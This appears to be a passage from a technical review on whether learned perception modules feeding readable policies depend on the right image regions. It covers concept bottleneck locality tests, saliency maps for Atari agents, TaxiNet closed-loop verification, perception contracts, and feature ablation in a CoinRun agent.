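Furby and colleagues suspected that the labels were the cause. Koh and colleagues' labels describe the species, so male and female mallards have the same labels although they look different. A detector can therefore predict "white tail" correctly by recognising the species from any part of the bird.

A later study, *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2024), tested this idea on pictures of three playing cards, where each concept is the presence of a particular card. In two sets of pictures, the 52 cards appeared in many combinations. In a third set, each type of poker hand always consisted of the same three cards, as if every bird of a species had identical features.

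Concept accuracy was above 99.9% on all three sets, but the saliency maps differed. With varied combinations, most concepts had 70% to 80% of their positive relevance on the right card. A network trained without concept labels put 30% to 40% there, about what one card in three would get by chance. With fixed hands, the share on the right card was low for most concepts. The Two and Four of Hearts, for example, appeared only together, so either card was enough to predict both. The Four of Clubs appeared in two different hands, and its detector did use the right card.

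The card results suggest that variety in the combinations is what matters, and labelling images individually makes that variety easier to provide. The same study's results on chest X-rays are less clear. At most about 40% of the relevance fell inside the regions that radiologists had marked, and detectors trained with fixed labels did better on some findings. Those detectors used much the same area for every finding, which helps when that area happens to be the right one. The X-ray maps also came from Guided Grad-CAM, which failed the test by Adebayo and colleagues.

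### Saliency maps of game-playing agents

Researchers use saliency maps to explain a policy's behaviour over many frames. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims about agents that researchers had supported with saliency maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues tested three explanations by changing the state of the game and having the game render the altered screens. In Breakout, saliency maps often highlight a gap in the wall of bricks, and a popular explanation is that the agent aims for the gap. When they shifted the bricks sideways, the gap's salience changed with its position. If the agent recognised gaps in general, the maps should have been similar each time.

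In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player. The researchers altered the score in several ways, such as resetting it to zero every few steps. These changes worsened the agent's play by different amounts, but the saliency maps stayed almost the same. The researchers also found no substantial relationship between an enemy's salience and its distance from the player, although closer enemies had seemed more salient.

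"Exploratory Not Explanatory" concludes that saliency maps are useful for exploring but not for explaining. In the Amidar experiment, for example, the maps correctly highlighted the score, which few people would have thought to test, but they didn't show how the agent used it. Similarly, the Pong maps marked the opponent's paddle without showing how the agent used it.

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues for using saliency maps more systematically, by measuring attention patterns instead of interpreting single pictures. This makes comparisons less subjective, but any errors in the maps carry over into the measurements. Checking for them requires a system whose workings are already known, and *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) proposes a simulated Atari console for this purpose.

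### Changing the image outside the region

Raman and colleagues measured locality by changing images. Their first measure, locality leakage, is the largest change in a concept's value that anyone can cause without touching its local region:

max |f_j(x′) − f_j(x)| over all x′ that agree with x on L_j(x).

This measure is an average over the concepts. Despite its similar name, it does not measure concept leakage, which concerns extra information in a concept's value, wherever in the image that information comes from.

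They started with artificial images of one to eight shapes. Each shape was a triangle or a square, chosen independently, so one shape could not be used to predict another. Networks with three to seven layers got every concept right. Yet locality leakage was at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and above 0.9 for all the seven-layer networks. It remained at 1.0 for these networks when the researchers held constant either the number of weights or the area of the image that each final unit covers, so they attribute the increase to depth. In a simpler type of network, however, adding layers generally reduced leakage. Neither a penalty on large weights nor training on adversarial images brought leakage below 0.6 without reducing accuracy.

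This measure describes the worst case, because the search can produce patterns that no camera or game would show. A value of 1.0 means that someone could manipulate the concept from outside its region, but it doesn't show that other regions affect the concept in ordinary use.

Another of their measures uses only real images and takes the largest difference between a detector's outputs on two images with the same true concept value. Training on half of the available concept combinations reduced this difference to 0.06 for the artificial images and 0.14 for photographs of birds and everyday scenes. This agrees with the playing-card results, but the measure also counts ordinary detection errors, so it is weaker evidence about locality.

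The last measure compares the effect of masking a concept's own region with that of masking another concept's region. The table includes concept embedding models, which represent each concept with a vector as well as a score, and a label-free model, which needs no human concept labels.

| Images and model | Locality leakage | Change when own region is masked | Change when another region is masked |
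|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, ordinary bottleneck | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Shapes, concept embeddings | 0.72 | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Birds, ordinary bottleneck | – | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds, label-free | – | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Birds, concept embeddings | – | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Everyday scenes, ordinary bottleneck | – | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Everyday scenes, concept embeddings | – | 0.024 | 0.020 |

In bird images, masking the part a concept describes had almost the same effect as masking a different part. In one example, masking the tail did not change the predicted tail colour.

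The two measures disagree about the shapes. The ordinary bottleneck has the worst possible leakage, but under masking it responds almost ten times as strongly to the right shape as to another one. The concept embedding model has lower leakage but hardly distinguishes between the shapes. (The caption of Raman and colleagues' table says that they left out masking for the shapes, although the table gives these values, so they need some caution.)

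Raman and colleagues recommend newer models such as concept embeddings as a partial remedy. The masking results for photographs don't support this well, since these models barely respond to any mask, even one over the concept's region. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) interprets the bird results as insensitivity to the concept's region. This seems the better interpretation, because a detector that ignored the image would score zero in both columns.

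### When context helps

A concept detector can reasonably use other parts of an image when the relevant part is hidden, as a person would. Some of the bird photographs hide the tail, and Raman and colleagues acknowledge that predicting its colour then requires evidence such as the colour of the chest.

They also prove a bound on how well such guesses can work. Suppose there are s cues, each present in at least a fraction β of images, and each cue predicts the concept correctly at least a fraction 1 − α of the time when it is present. Some detector that uses only these cues then has an error rate of at most

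α + (1 − β)^s.

With five cues, α = 0.02 and β = 0.5, the error bound is about 5%, so a detector could be about 95% accurate about tails without using any pixels of the tail. The proof multiplies the probabilities that each cue is missing, which is valid only if the cues occur independently. A bird's features are correlated, so the real error could be larger.

Standard labels can reward a detector for guessing. Saralajew and colleagues compared the labels for each species with what an annotator recorded for each photograph, and the two agreed only 82% of the time. Some of the disagreement comes from careless annotation, but much of it comes from features that are typical of the species and not visible in the photograph. They argue that a detector can score well above 82% on the species labels only by predicting features that aren't visible.

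Raman and colleagues reply that such detectors may be accurate, but a person can no longer treat the concept value as evidence that the concept is present. How much this matters depends on the program. Context is useful when a rule needs only a good guess about a hidden object, but risky when the rule has to work in unusual situations, because the usual correlations may fail. A Pong detector that estimates ball.y from the opponent's paddle will be wrong when the opponent stands still, as it does in one of the modified games by Blüml and colleagues. In a safer design, the detector would report that the ball is hidden and the program would specify what to assume, so that the guess appears in readable code.

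Covering a part is a poor way to distinguish harmless from harmful use of context, because a detector that uses the chest only when the tail is hidden will also use it when a mask hides the tail. Repainting a white tail in another colour is a better test, since a detector that still outputs "white" is not using the tail's visible colour. The bird results are some evidence against the harmless explanation, because masking an unrelated part changed the values about as much as masking the right part did, even though the right part was still visible.

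### Detectors limited to small patches

Saralajew and colleagues built a detector that computes each concept score from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels. The score is the highest value from any patch, so anyone can see which patch produced it. This restriction lowered concept accuracy from 95.8% to 90.4%, and patches of 9 by 9 pixels lowered it to 76.2%.

The detector did not always use the right part of the bird, even with small patches. The table shows how often the chosen patch was close to the part that the concept names.

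| Labels used in training | Head concepts | Body concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Same for the whole species | 80% | 18% |
| Separate for each photograph | 59% | 46% |

When trained on species labels, the detector often used the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail, because the head is a good indicator of species. Training on labels for each photograph reduced this bias, but the detector still correctly located only 8% of tail concepts and 4% of leg concepts.

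They then blurred parts of the birds. With species labels, blurring the right part lowered the patch-based scores by an average of 0.44 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with about 0.08 for a random area and 0.28 for an unrelated part. In a concept embedding model, with scores from 0 to 1, blurring the right part changed the predicted species in 19% of cases but lowered the score by only 0.03, so a person watching only the concept scores would have seen almost no sign of the blurring.

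### Training detectors to use the right region

Several recent methods try to teach detectors to predict each concept from its own region of the image. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) addresses detectors that need no human concept labels and often rely on unrelated regions. Saralajew and colleagues report that such detectors kept 87% to 90% of a concept's score after the concept's region was deleted. Jeon and Lee's method gives each concept a prototype, a typical image feature that helps to find the region from which to predict the concept.

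Yan and colleagues use outlines of the relevant regions during training. Their method has three parts:

- It matches the image features inside each outlined region to the right concept.
- It rewards evidence inside the region and penalises evidence outside it.
- It blurs either the right region or a similar-sized control region, and trains the score to fall more in the first case.

The last part is needed because, as they point out, evidence in the right place doesn't guarantee dependence on that place.

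They evaluated the method by drawing a 90-by-90-pixel window around the peak of each saliency map and checking whether the window touched the right region. On birds, their detector passed 98.4% of the time, and the best of twelve other methods passed 56.2%. When they trained the same network without the three parts, the pass rate fell to 17.8%. Species and concept accuracy barely changed, so neither would have revealed the problem. With outlines and concept labels on only 5% of the training images, the method still beat the others on all six datasets.

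The window is large, covering about a sixth of the image, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that it accepts peaks that are merely close. A more informative test removes regions from the image, using a different procedure from the one used in training. Across the datasets, removing the right region lowered the concept score by 0.20 to 3.26 standard deviations with the full method, compared with 0.10 to 0.84 without its third part. Removing a control region lowered the score by at most 0.21 in both cases. The drop of only 0.20 means that, on at least one dataset, the detector still depended only weakly on the right region even with the full method.

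### Tests on robot policies

Similar tests now exist for policies that control robots from images. *See like a Robot* (2026) describes a policy whose input gives a position in space for each pixel. Masking the target object and the robot lowered its success rate on eight pick-and-place tasks. The policy still succeeded 51.5% of the time when the same mask covered an irrelevant place, and 52.5% when it covered the same number of scattered pixels. These controls matter because any mask disturbs the image.

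*VLA-Trace* (2026) uses masks to check whether the robot needs the regions that attention weights highlight. It masks target objects, the gripper, the robot's body and the background separately, and interprets each drop in performance according to which region was masked and how it was replaced. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) is stricter about context and treats any dependence on irrelevant regions, such as wall colours or reflections, as spurious. This requires knowing in advance which regions are irrelevant, which is easier to judge for a wall than for an opponent's paddle.

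These tests measure the robot's actions or success, not the values of named concepts. In a system of the form P(f(x)), an auditor can also test each feature directly, which is more sensitive. Suppose moving the opponent changes the detected ball.y from 60 to 70 although the ball stays still. If the paddle is at 90, the action is still "up" and a test of the action misses the error, but if the paddle is at 65, the same error would move it the wrong way.

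## What reading the program shows about the whole system

An audit of the program means reading, testing or formally verifying P without examining f. The case for such an audit rests on three premises:

1. The image affects the action only through the features z.
2. The program shows how the action depends on z.
3. Each feature depends on the thing it names and on nothing else.

If all three premises are true, the program shows which things in the world the system responds to. For example, a Pong program that reads only ball.y and paddle.y would respond only to the ball and its own paddle. The reasoning is valid, so the value of an audit depends on whether the premises are true.

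### How well the premises hold

Side channels violate the assumption that the image affects the action only through z. For example, Zabounidis and colleagues passed unnamed numbers to the policy alongside the concepts, and the neural skills in NEXUS choose individual moves after the rules have selected a skill. Neither problem arises if P reads only z and its output is the final action.

An audit of a long program is still valid, but it takes more work because readers can't easily see how the action depends on z. The 769-node Pong tree determines every action exactly, yet few people could predict its behaviour from its text. Software can do part of the audit by tracing which tests led to an action or by searching for inputs that violate a stated property.

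When perception is learned, leakage, reasoning shortcuts and a lack of locality can each break the premise about what features depend on. The program P cannot prevent this, and its text stays the same when it happens. The premise is much more likely to hold for features read from a simulator's memory, which is why deleting the opponent from the SCoBots agents' inputs worked.

### The program's share of the sensitivity

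If the policy is smooth, as the equations of Luo and colleagues are, the chain rule separates what an audit can find from what it misses. Let w be any quantity in the scene, such as the height of the opponent's paddle. Then

∂a/∂w = Σ_i (∂P/∂z_i) × (∂z_i/∂w).

In each product, ∂P/∂z_i is how strongly the program's output responds to feature i, and ∂z_i/∂w is how strongly the detector's value for that feature responds to w. Auditing the program reveals only ∂P/∂z_i. If this is zero everywhere, the feature has no influence and its detector doesn't matter. If it isn't, the action may depend on anything that changes the detector's output, including objects that don't appear in the program.

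A decision tree has no useful derivative, because its action changes only when a feature crosses a threshold. An auditor can instead compare the tree's action before and after a change in the scene. Whether the action changes depends on how far the feature moves and whether the tree has a threshold between the feature's old and new values.

### A detector that mixes two objects

Suppose a Pong program moves the paddle up if ball.y < paddle.y and down otherwise. The detector locates the agent's own paddle correctly, but it computes the ball's height as

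ball.y = 0.2 × ball + 0.8 × enemy,

where "ball" and "enemy" are the true heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. In ordinary play the opponent follows the ball. If it always stays within 2 pixels of the ball, the error is at most 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 pixels, which would easily pass the 5-pixel tolerance used to test OCAtari.

If the enemy is at 40 and the ball is at 140, the detector reports the ball's height as 0.2 × 140 + 0.8 × 40 = 60. If the agent's paddle is at 100, the program moves it up, away from the ball. The designer removed "enemy" from the program's inputs, but the program still depends on the enemy's position because it affects ball.y. If the enemy stood still at 80, the reported height would stay between 64 and 106 wherever the ball went, and the agent's paddle would hover near the middle of the screen.

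A smooth version of the program shows why ordinary play hides the problem. Let the paddle's upward speed be 0.5 × (paddle.y − ball.y), where ball.y changes by 0.2 for each pixel the ball moves and by 0.8 for each pixel the opponent moves. The speed falls by 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 1 when only the ball moves down 10 pixels, and by 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4 when only the opponent does. Someone who had read only the program would expect 5 and 0. When both move down 10 pixels together, as in ordinary play, the speed falls by 5, which is what that reader would expect.

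### What holds for any detector

Reading the program supports some conclusions about the whole system even if the features mean nothing. Two images with the same feature values z always get the same action. If no branch of the program outputs a certain action, no image can lead to it.

Bounds on the action can also carry over to the whole system. Suppose a proof shows that L ≤ P(z) ≤ U for every z in a range Z, and the code clips the detector's outputs to Z before P reads them. Then L ≤ P(f(x)) ≤ U for every image x, including images of random noise. The bounds that Verma and colleagues proved for their racing programs would need such clipping, because TrackPos can leave the assumed range.

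Such guarantees can limit how hard a car accelerates, but they can't establish that it brakes for pedestrians, since that depends on what the detector outputs when a pedestrian is there. A robustness proof can account for limited detector error. If the action stays the same for feature errors up to ε, and the detector's current error is at most ε, the system acts as it would with the true values. For the mixed detector, ε = 1.6 pixels is enough in ordinary play, but the error in the altered scene is 80 pixels, which a proof for ε = 1.6 doesn't cover.

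### Whether accuracy tests can fill the gap

Tests on new images can provide evidence that the features are right. If a detector makes no errors on 3,000 frames drawn at random from ordinary play, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about one such frame in 1,000. If the system will only ever be used in ordinary play, its users may need no more evidence than this.

But the mixed detector would pass the same test, because in ordinary play the opponent almost never moves without the ball. A single edited pair of frames would reveal the error, since moving only the opponent by 10 pixels shifts the reported ball position by 8 pixels.

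An auditor who knows every object's true position might also find the dependence in ordinary frames. The mixed detector's error is always 0.8 times the gap between the opponent and the ball, so even small errors follow a clear pattern. In a real detector, random errors of several pixels could hide that pattern.

### Finding a fault on the runway

Another defence of program audits is that separate modules at least make faults easy to locate. Good evidence for this comes from TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a runway or taxiway. The network estimates the plane's distance from the line and its heading angle from a camera image. A short handwritten controller turns these two numbers into a steering command.

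Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested the complete system in a flight simulator. They varied the time of day, clouds, rain and the plane's starting position, and ran each test for 30 seconds. The plane had to come within 1.5 metres of the centre line in the first 10 seconds and then stay there. It did so in 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs, and it left the runway entirely in 9.1%.

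To find the faulty module, the researchers replaced the network's estimates with the true values and repeated the failed runs. The plane then met the requirement every time, so all the failures came from the network. An audit of the controller would have correctly found nothing wrong.

This method works less well when one module has adapted to another's mistakes. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied a system that writes captions for photographs. A detector lists words for what is in the photograph, a language model writes candidate captions, and a third component picks the best. People corrected the output of one component at a time. The system improved by 18% when they corrected the detector, by 3% when they corrected the language model and by 27% when they corrected the final choice. The designers had expected the detector to matter more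 than the final choice.

Some corrections made the captions worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed "computer". Given a correct list, the language model gave a bear in glasses a low probability and described a person instead. The same problem can occur when a program's thresholds compensate for a detector's errors. True values will then make the program play worse, and the test will seem to show that the program is at fault. TaxiNet's controller avoided this because people wrote it without fitting it to the network's errors.

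Knowing which module failed also doesn't explain why it failed. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the plane did badly between 2 and 3 pm under a clear sky, although the runway was bright and easy to see. The plane's own shadow moved across the images during the afternoon, so they ran cloudless tests at different times of day, once normally and once with shadows switched off in the simulator. Without shadows, the strong afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

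Switching off shadows edits a single part of the scene, as moving only the opponent does in Pong. This is more informative than comparing sunny with cloudy weather, because clouds also change the brightness. It also shows that the premise about features can fail in a realistic system, because the estimated position depended on the shadow as well as on the plane's position.

Retraining on images from a wider range of conditions raised the success rate to 82%, and a version trained on a more even sample of those conditions reached 83% and left the runway in only 0.6% of runs. Performance no longer varied with the time of day, but the better network still failed where another runway crossed the test runway and hid its markings. Editing scenes reveals only the dependencies that somebody thinks to test, though an automatic search over conditions can suggest candidates.

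### Combining the program with measured errors

The next step is to calculate how a detector's errors affect the plane over time. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, did this for TaxiNet with a simplified model. They divided the plane's distance from the centre line into five ranges and its heading into three, giving 15 states. Their controller has nine rules, which fit in a small table:

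| Estimated position | Heading left | Heading straight | Heading right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left of the line | turn right | turn right | go straight |
| On the line | turn right | go straight | turn left |
| Right of the line | go straight | turn left | turn left |

This program is nearly ideal to audit. A reader can trace its rules through the published model of the plane's movement and confirm that, if the estimates are correct, the plane returns to the centre line from any of the 15 states in at most four steps.

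Păsăreanu and colleagues then replaced the camera and network with a table of measured errors. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions and counted how often it reported each estimate z when the true state was s. This gives a probability α(s, z). The probability that the plane moves from state s to state s′ is then

Σ_z α(s, z) × [D(s, P(z)) = s′],

where D gives the next state after an action, and the bracket is 1 if the equation inside is true and 0 otherwise. A program called a model checker combines these steps and calculates the probability that the plane ever leaves the taxiway or turns by more than 35 degrees.

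In this simplified form, TaxiNet got the position right 62% of the time and the heading 70%. In 30% of images where the plane was heading straight, the network reported that it was heading left. The published probabilities imply that a plane exactly on the line and heading straight turns away from it in 39% of steps, and has about a 1% chance of having turned too far by the end of the second step. Reading the nine rules would not reveal this, because with correct estimates a plane in that state would go straight forever.

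To reduce the risk, the researchers added a check on the network's internal values, based on patterns that tended to accompany errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. About 82% of images passed. If an image fails, the system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of consecutive failures. Accuracy on the images that passed was somewhat higher, at 66% for position and 76% for heading, and the calculated risk fell.

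The calculation also gave a very low probability of aborting, but it assumes that each new image passes independently with the same probability. This is doubtful on a real taxiway, where a shadow that causes one image to fail will probably still be there in the next.

The method works for a network of any size without access to its weights, but it requires test images representative of real use. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, for example, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) separated the TaxiNet images by brightness and found that the network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. They then calculated the risk of a serious deviation over two successive stretches of 20 steps each, for a plane that almost always starts on the line and heading straight.

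| Light in the two stretches | Highest probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The controller is the same in every row. The pooled figure overstates the risk in good light by a factor of ten and greatly understates it in the dark. Watson and colleagues point out that nobody could have detected this dependence on light without separate error tables. Someone still has to choose the categories, and a split by brightness alone would probably miss the effect of shadows.

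They also derived a rule for conditions that change unpredictably. Suppose that in each kind of light, a plane that starts a stretch within certain limits has an error with probability at most ε, and otherwise ends within the same limits. Then the probability of an error over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k, whatever order the kinds of light come in. With ε = 0.01 and k = 20, the bound is about 18%. It is not tight, but it doesn't require listing every possible sequence.

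*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) tests runtime protection on a taxiing task with 15 states. Its detector outputs a set of possible states, calibrated to contain the true state with a chosen probability. The agent may take only actions that are safe for every state in the set. A readable controller helps because people can easily see what it would do in each of those states.

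### Perception contracts

Error tables give the risk for the errors a detector makes. A perception contract instead specifies which errors the rest of the system can tolerate. Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, start from a controller that is provably safe when perception is perfect. The proof uses an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every step. A contract is a relation C(p, z) between the true values p and the estimates z with this property:

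If the invariant holds and C(p, z) is true, then it still holds after the controller acts on z.

The main theorem follows by induction. If the estimates satisfy the contract in every situation the system can reach, the invariant never fails, so the system is safe. The theorem also requires the mathematical model of the environment to cover everything the real environment can do.

In Pong, a similar condition is that the reported ball must be on the same side of the paddle as the real one. An error of 30 pixels is harmless when the ball is 40 pixels from the paddle, but an error of 2 pixels may matter when the ball is 1 pixel away. The mixed detector breaks this condition when the paddle is at 100 and the detector reports the ball at 60 instead of 140.

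Astorga and colleagues built contracts for a simulated electric car that keeps to a lane 4 metres wide. A neural network estimates the car's offset d from the centre line and its heading error ψ, and the controller steers by

ψ + arctan(0.45 × d / speed),

up to a maximum angle. The invariant requires √(d² + ψ²) not to increase. Near the centre of the lane this is too strict, since a tiny error can place the car on the wrong side of the line, so a second version allows increases up to a small limit.

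To find each contract, a learning algorithm proposes a decision tree that accepts the network's harmless estimates on training images and rejects the harmful ones. A solver then looks for a pair of values that the tree accepts but that would break the invariant. If it finds one, the algorithm adds the pair to the data as a harmful example and proposes a new tree.

The researchers used 24,144 images and divided the car's positions and headings into 40 regions. Even with the relaxed invariant, ten regions contained images on which the network's estimate led to a violation. They report that the network often fails when the car is at the edge of the road and facing away from the centre, and that the controller then drives it off the road. With speeds between 2.5 and 3 metres per second, they found a contract for all 40 regions, but in the ten unsafe regions it covers only the harmless images.

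One printed contract applies when the car is 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of the centre line and turned slightly towards it. Let y be the true distance to the left and θ the true heading, so that perfect estimates are d = −y and ψ = −θ. The contract is:

```
if y + θ + d + ψ >= 0.163:
    require y + θ - ψ >= 0.859 and y + θ + d + ψ < 0.415
else:
    require θ + ψ < 0.132
```

Suppose the car is 1 metre from the line with θ = −0.12, and the network gets the heading right. If it estimates the distance at 0.9 metres, the first sum is 0.1 and the contract holds. If it estimates 0.8 metres, the sum is 0.2 and the contract fails, because y + θ − ψ is only 0.76. An estimate of 1.5 metres is acceptable. Overestimating the distance is less dangerous here than underestimating it, because it makes the car steer harder towards the centre.

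An estimate that breaks the contract doesn't always lead to harm. With the report of 0.8 metres, the steering formula would still have moved the car towards the centre. A contract guarantees safety for the estimates it accepts, but it may also reject some safe ones.

Only part of the safety guarantee can be proved. A solver can check that the car stays safe if the network satisfies the contract, although Astorga and colleagues accepted some contracts when the solver returned only false alarms, which they acknowledge is not technically a proof. Whether the network always satisfies the contract can only be tested, because there is no mathematical description of all the images a camera might take. On 800 simulated drives, the contracts with the relaxed invariant classified 99.9% of estimates correctly in safe regions and between 80% and 89% in unsafe ones.

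Testing the detector is a good use for an audit of the program. The proof that the controller is safe with perfect perception is such an audit, and the contract turns that proof into a precise test. The test also catches mistakes that do no harm at the time. In one example, the network detected two lanes where there were three. At low speed the car stayed within the invariant, but the estimate failed the contract because it would have been unsafe at a higher speed. But the test requires the true position, so it works only in simulators and in places with extra sensors.

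Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) later extended contracts to changing conditions in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*. They allow a set of possible estimates for each true state and require the system to approach its goal whichever estimate it receives. They use this to find the range of lighting in which an automated landing system remains stable. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) applies contracts in reverse. Its method works out which true states could have produced a given estimate, then uses a rule about risk to select the state on which the controller should act. The method doesn't need the true position while the system is running, but the contract must cover the detector's real errors.

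### Replacing the camera with an image model

A formal proof about the detector itself needs a description of the images it will receive. Some researchers therefore train a second network, g, to draw the image that the camera would produce. If s is the true state and c stands for conditions such as lighting, the action becomes

a = P(f(g(s, c))).

The inputs are now a few numbers instead of thousands of pixels, so verification software can check every value within a range. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes a benchmark that combines a taxiing controller with such an image generator. The benchmark's inputs are two numbers for the plane's state and two that vary the image.

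In many generators, the numbers that vary the image have no physical meaning, so we can't tell which weather or lighting a proof over a range of them covers. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) leaves out these numbers and generates one image per state, which makes verification easier but omits variation in the surroundings. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, train a generator whose extra inputs are physical quantities. A proof then covers a stated set of conditions, even if they change at every step.

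They tested their verification procedure on emergency braking. For greyscale images from an existing generator, the best earlier method left 38% of the possible states undecided. Their procedure decided all of them, either by proving that the car was safe or by marking a small region as unsafe after finding a failure in it. For colour images, which nobody had verified before, their procedure decided over 80% of the states, using their own generator.

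Such a proof holds for the real system only as far as the generated images resemble real ones, as Akinwande and colleagues state. For example, if the generator never draws the plane's shadow, the proof could be valid while the real system fails whenever the shadow appears. The method shifts what remains to be checked from the detector to the image model. This is progress if the image model is easier to check, for instance by comparing its images with photographs taken under known conditions.

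### Looking inside an agent's vision network

All these methods treat the detector as a function to test or bound. Researchers can also study its internal parts, which may reveal a dependence that nobody thought to test. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives the most detailed example for a game-playing agent. The agent plays CoinRun, a game with randomly generated levels in which a character must dodge buzzsaws and enemies to reach a coin. One network maps each 64-by-64-pixel image to an action and an estimate of the chance of success. The agent has no readable program, but the network's early layers have to recognise objects as a detector would.

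The researchers measured how much each unit in a middle layer contributed to the estimated chance of success, and grouped the units into a few directions. They named each direction after the image patches that activated it most strongly, such as coins, buzzsaws or enemies moving left. These directions helped explain mistakes in the estimate. In one frame it jumped from 95% to 98% because the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin. In another it fell from 94% to 85% because the network misidentified the crouching character as a buzzsaw.

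To test the names, they removed one direction at a time. If h is the layer's output at a given location and v is the direction, the next layer receives

h − v (v · h) / |v|²,

which has no component along v. The table shows how often each type of object caused the agent to fail a level, as a percentage of 10,000 levels.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
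| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The edits mostly had the intended effect, which is much stronger evidence for the names than matching image patches. But removing the buzzsaw direction did much less damage than making the buzzsaws invisible, so the network must have other ways of detecting them. An auditor who finds one internal feature for an object may therefore have missed others.

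The names were also incomplete. The direction for coins responded strongly to a white square in the top left corner, which the game uses to show that the character is moving right at full speed. A program that read this direction as "coin" would sometimes be reading the character's speed. Later layers can separate the two because coins and the square appear in different parts of the screen, but a program that received only the total could not.

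The method depended on variety in training. On average, two researchers judged about 20% of a network's features interpretable after training on 100 levels and 84% after training on 100,000. Hilton and colleagues warn that these judgements were subjective and that the raters could partly guess which network they were looking at. Still, the pattern agrees with the playing-card experiments, where variety in training also helped.

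An auditor could use the same tools on the detector in a programmatic policy. In Pong, they could look inside the ball detector for a direction that tracks the opponent, remove it, and check whether ball.y changes. How widely such findings apply is not yet clear. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* studies a similar network in a game about keys and doors, and names replication in other games and networks as the most critical task for future work.

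Recent studies apply these methods to large robot models that turn images and instructions into movements. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) accepts an internal feature as a mechanism only if changing it has the expected effect on the robot's behaviour in a complete run. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) chooses the features in advance, so researchers can compare them with known true values. Choosing features in advance suits programmatic policies well, because the program's inputs are the quantities to look for.
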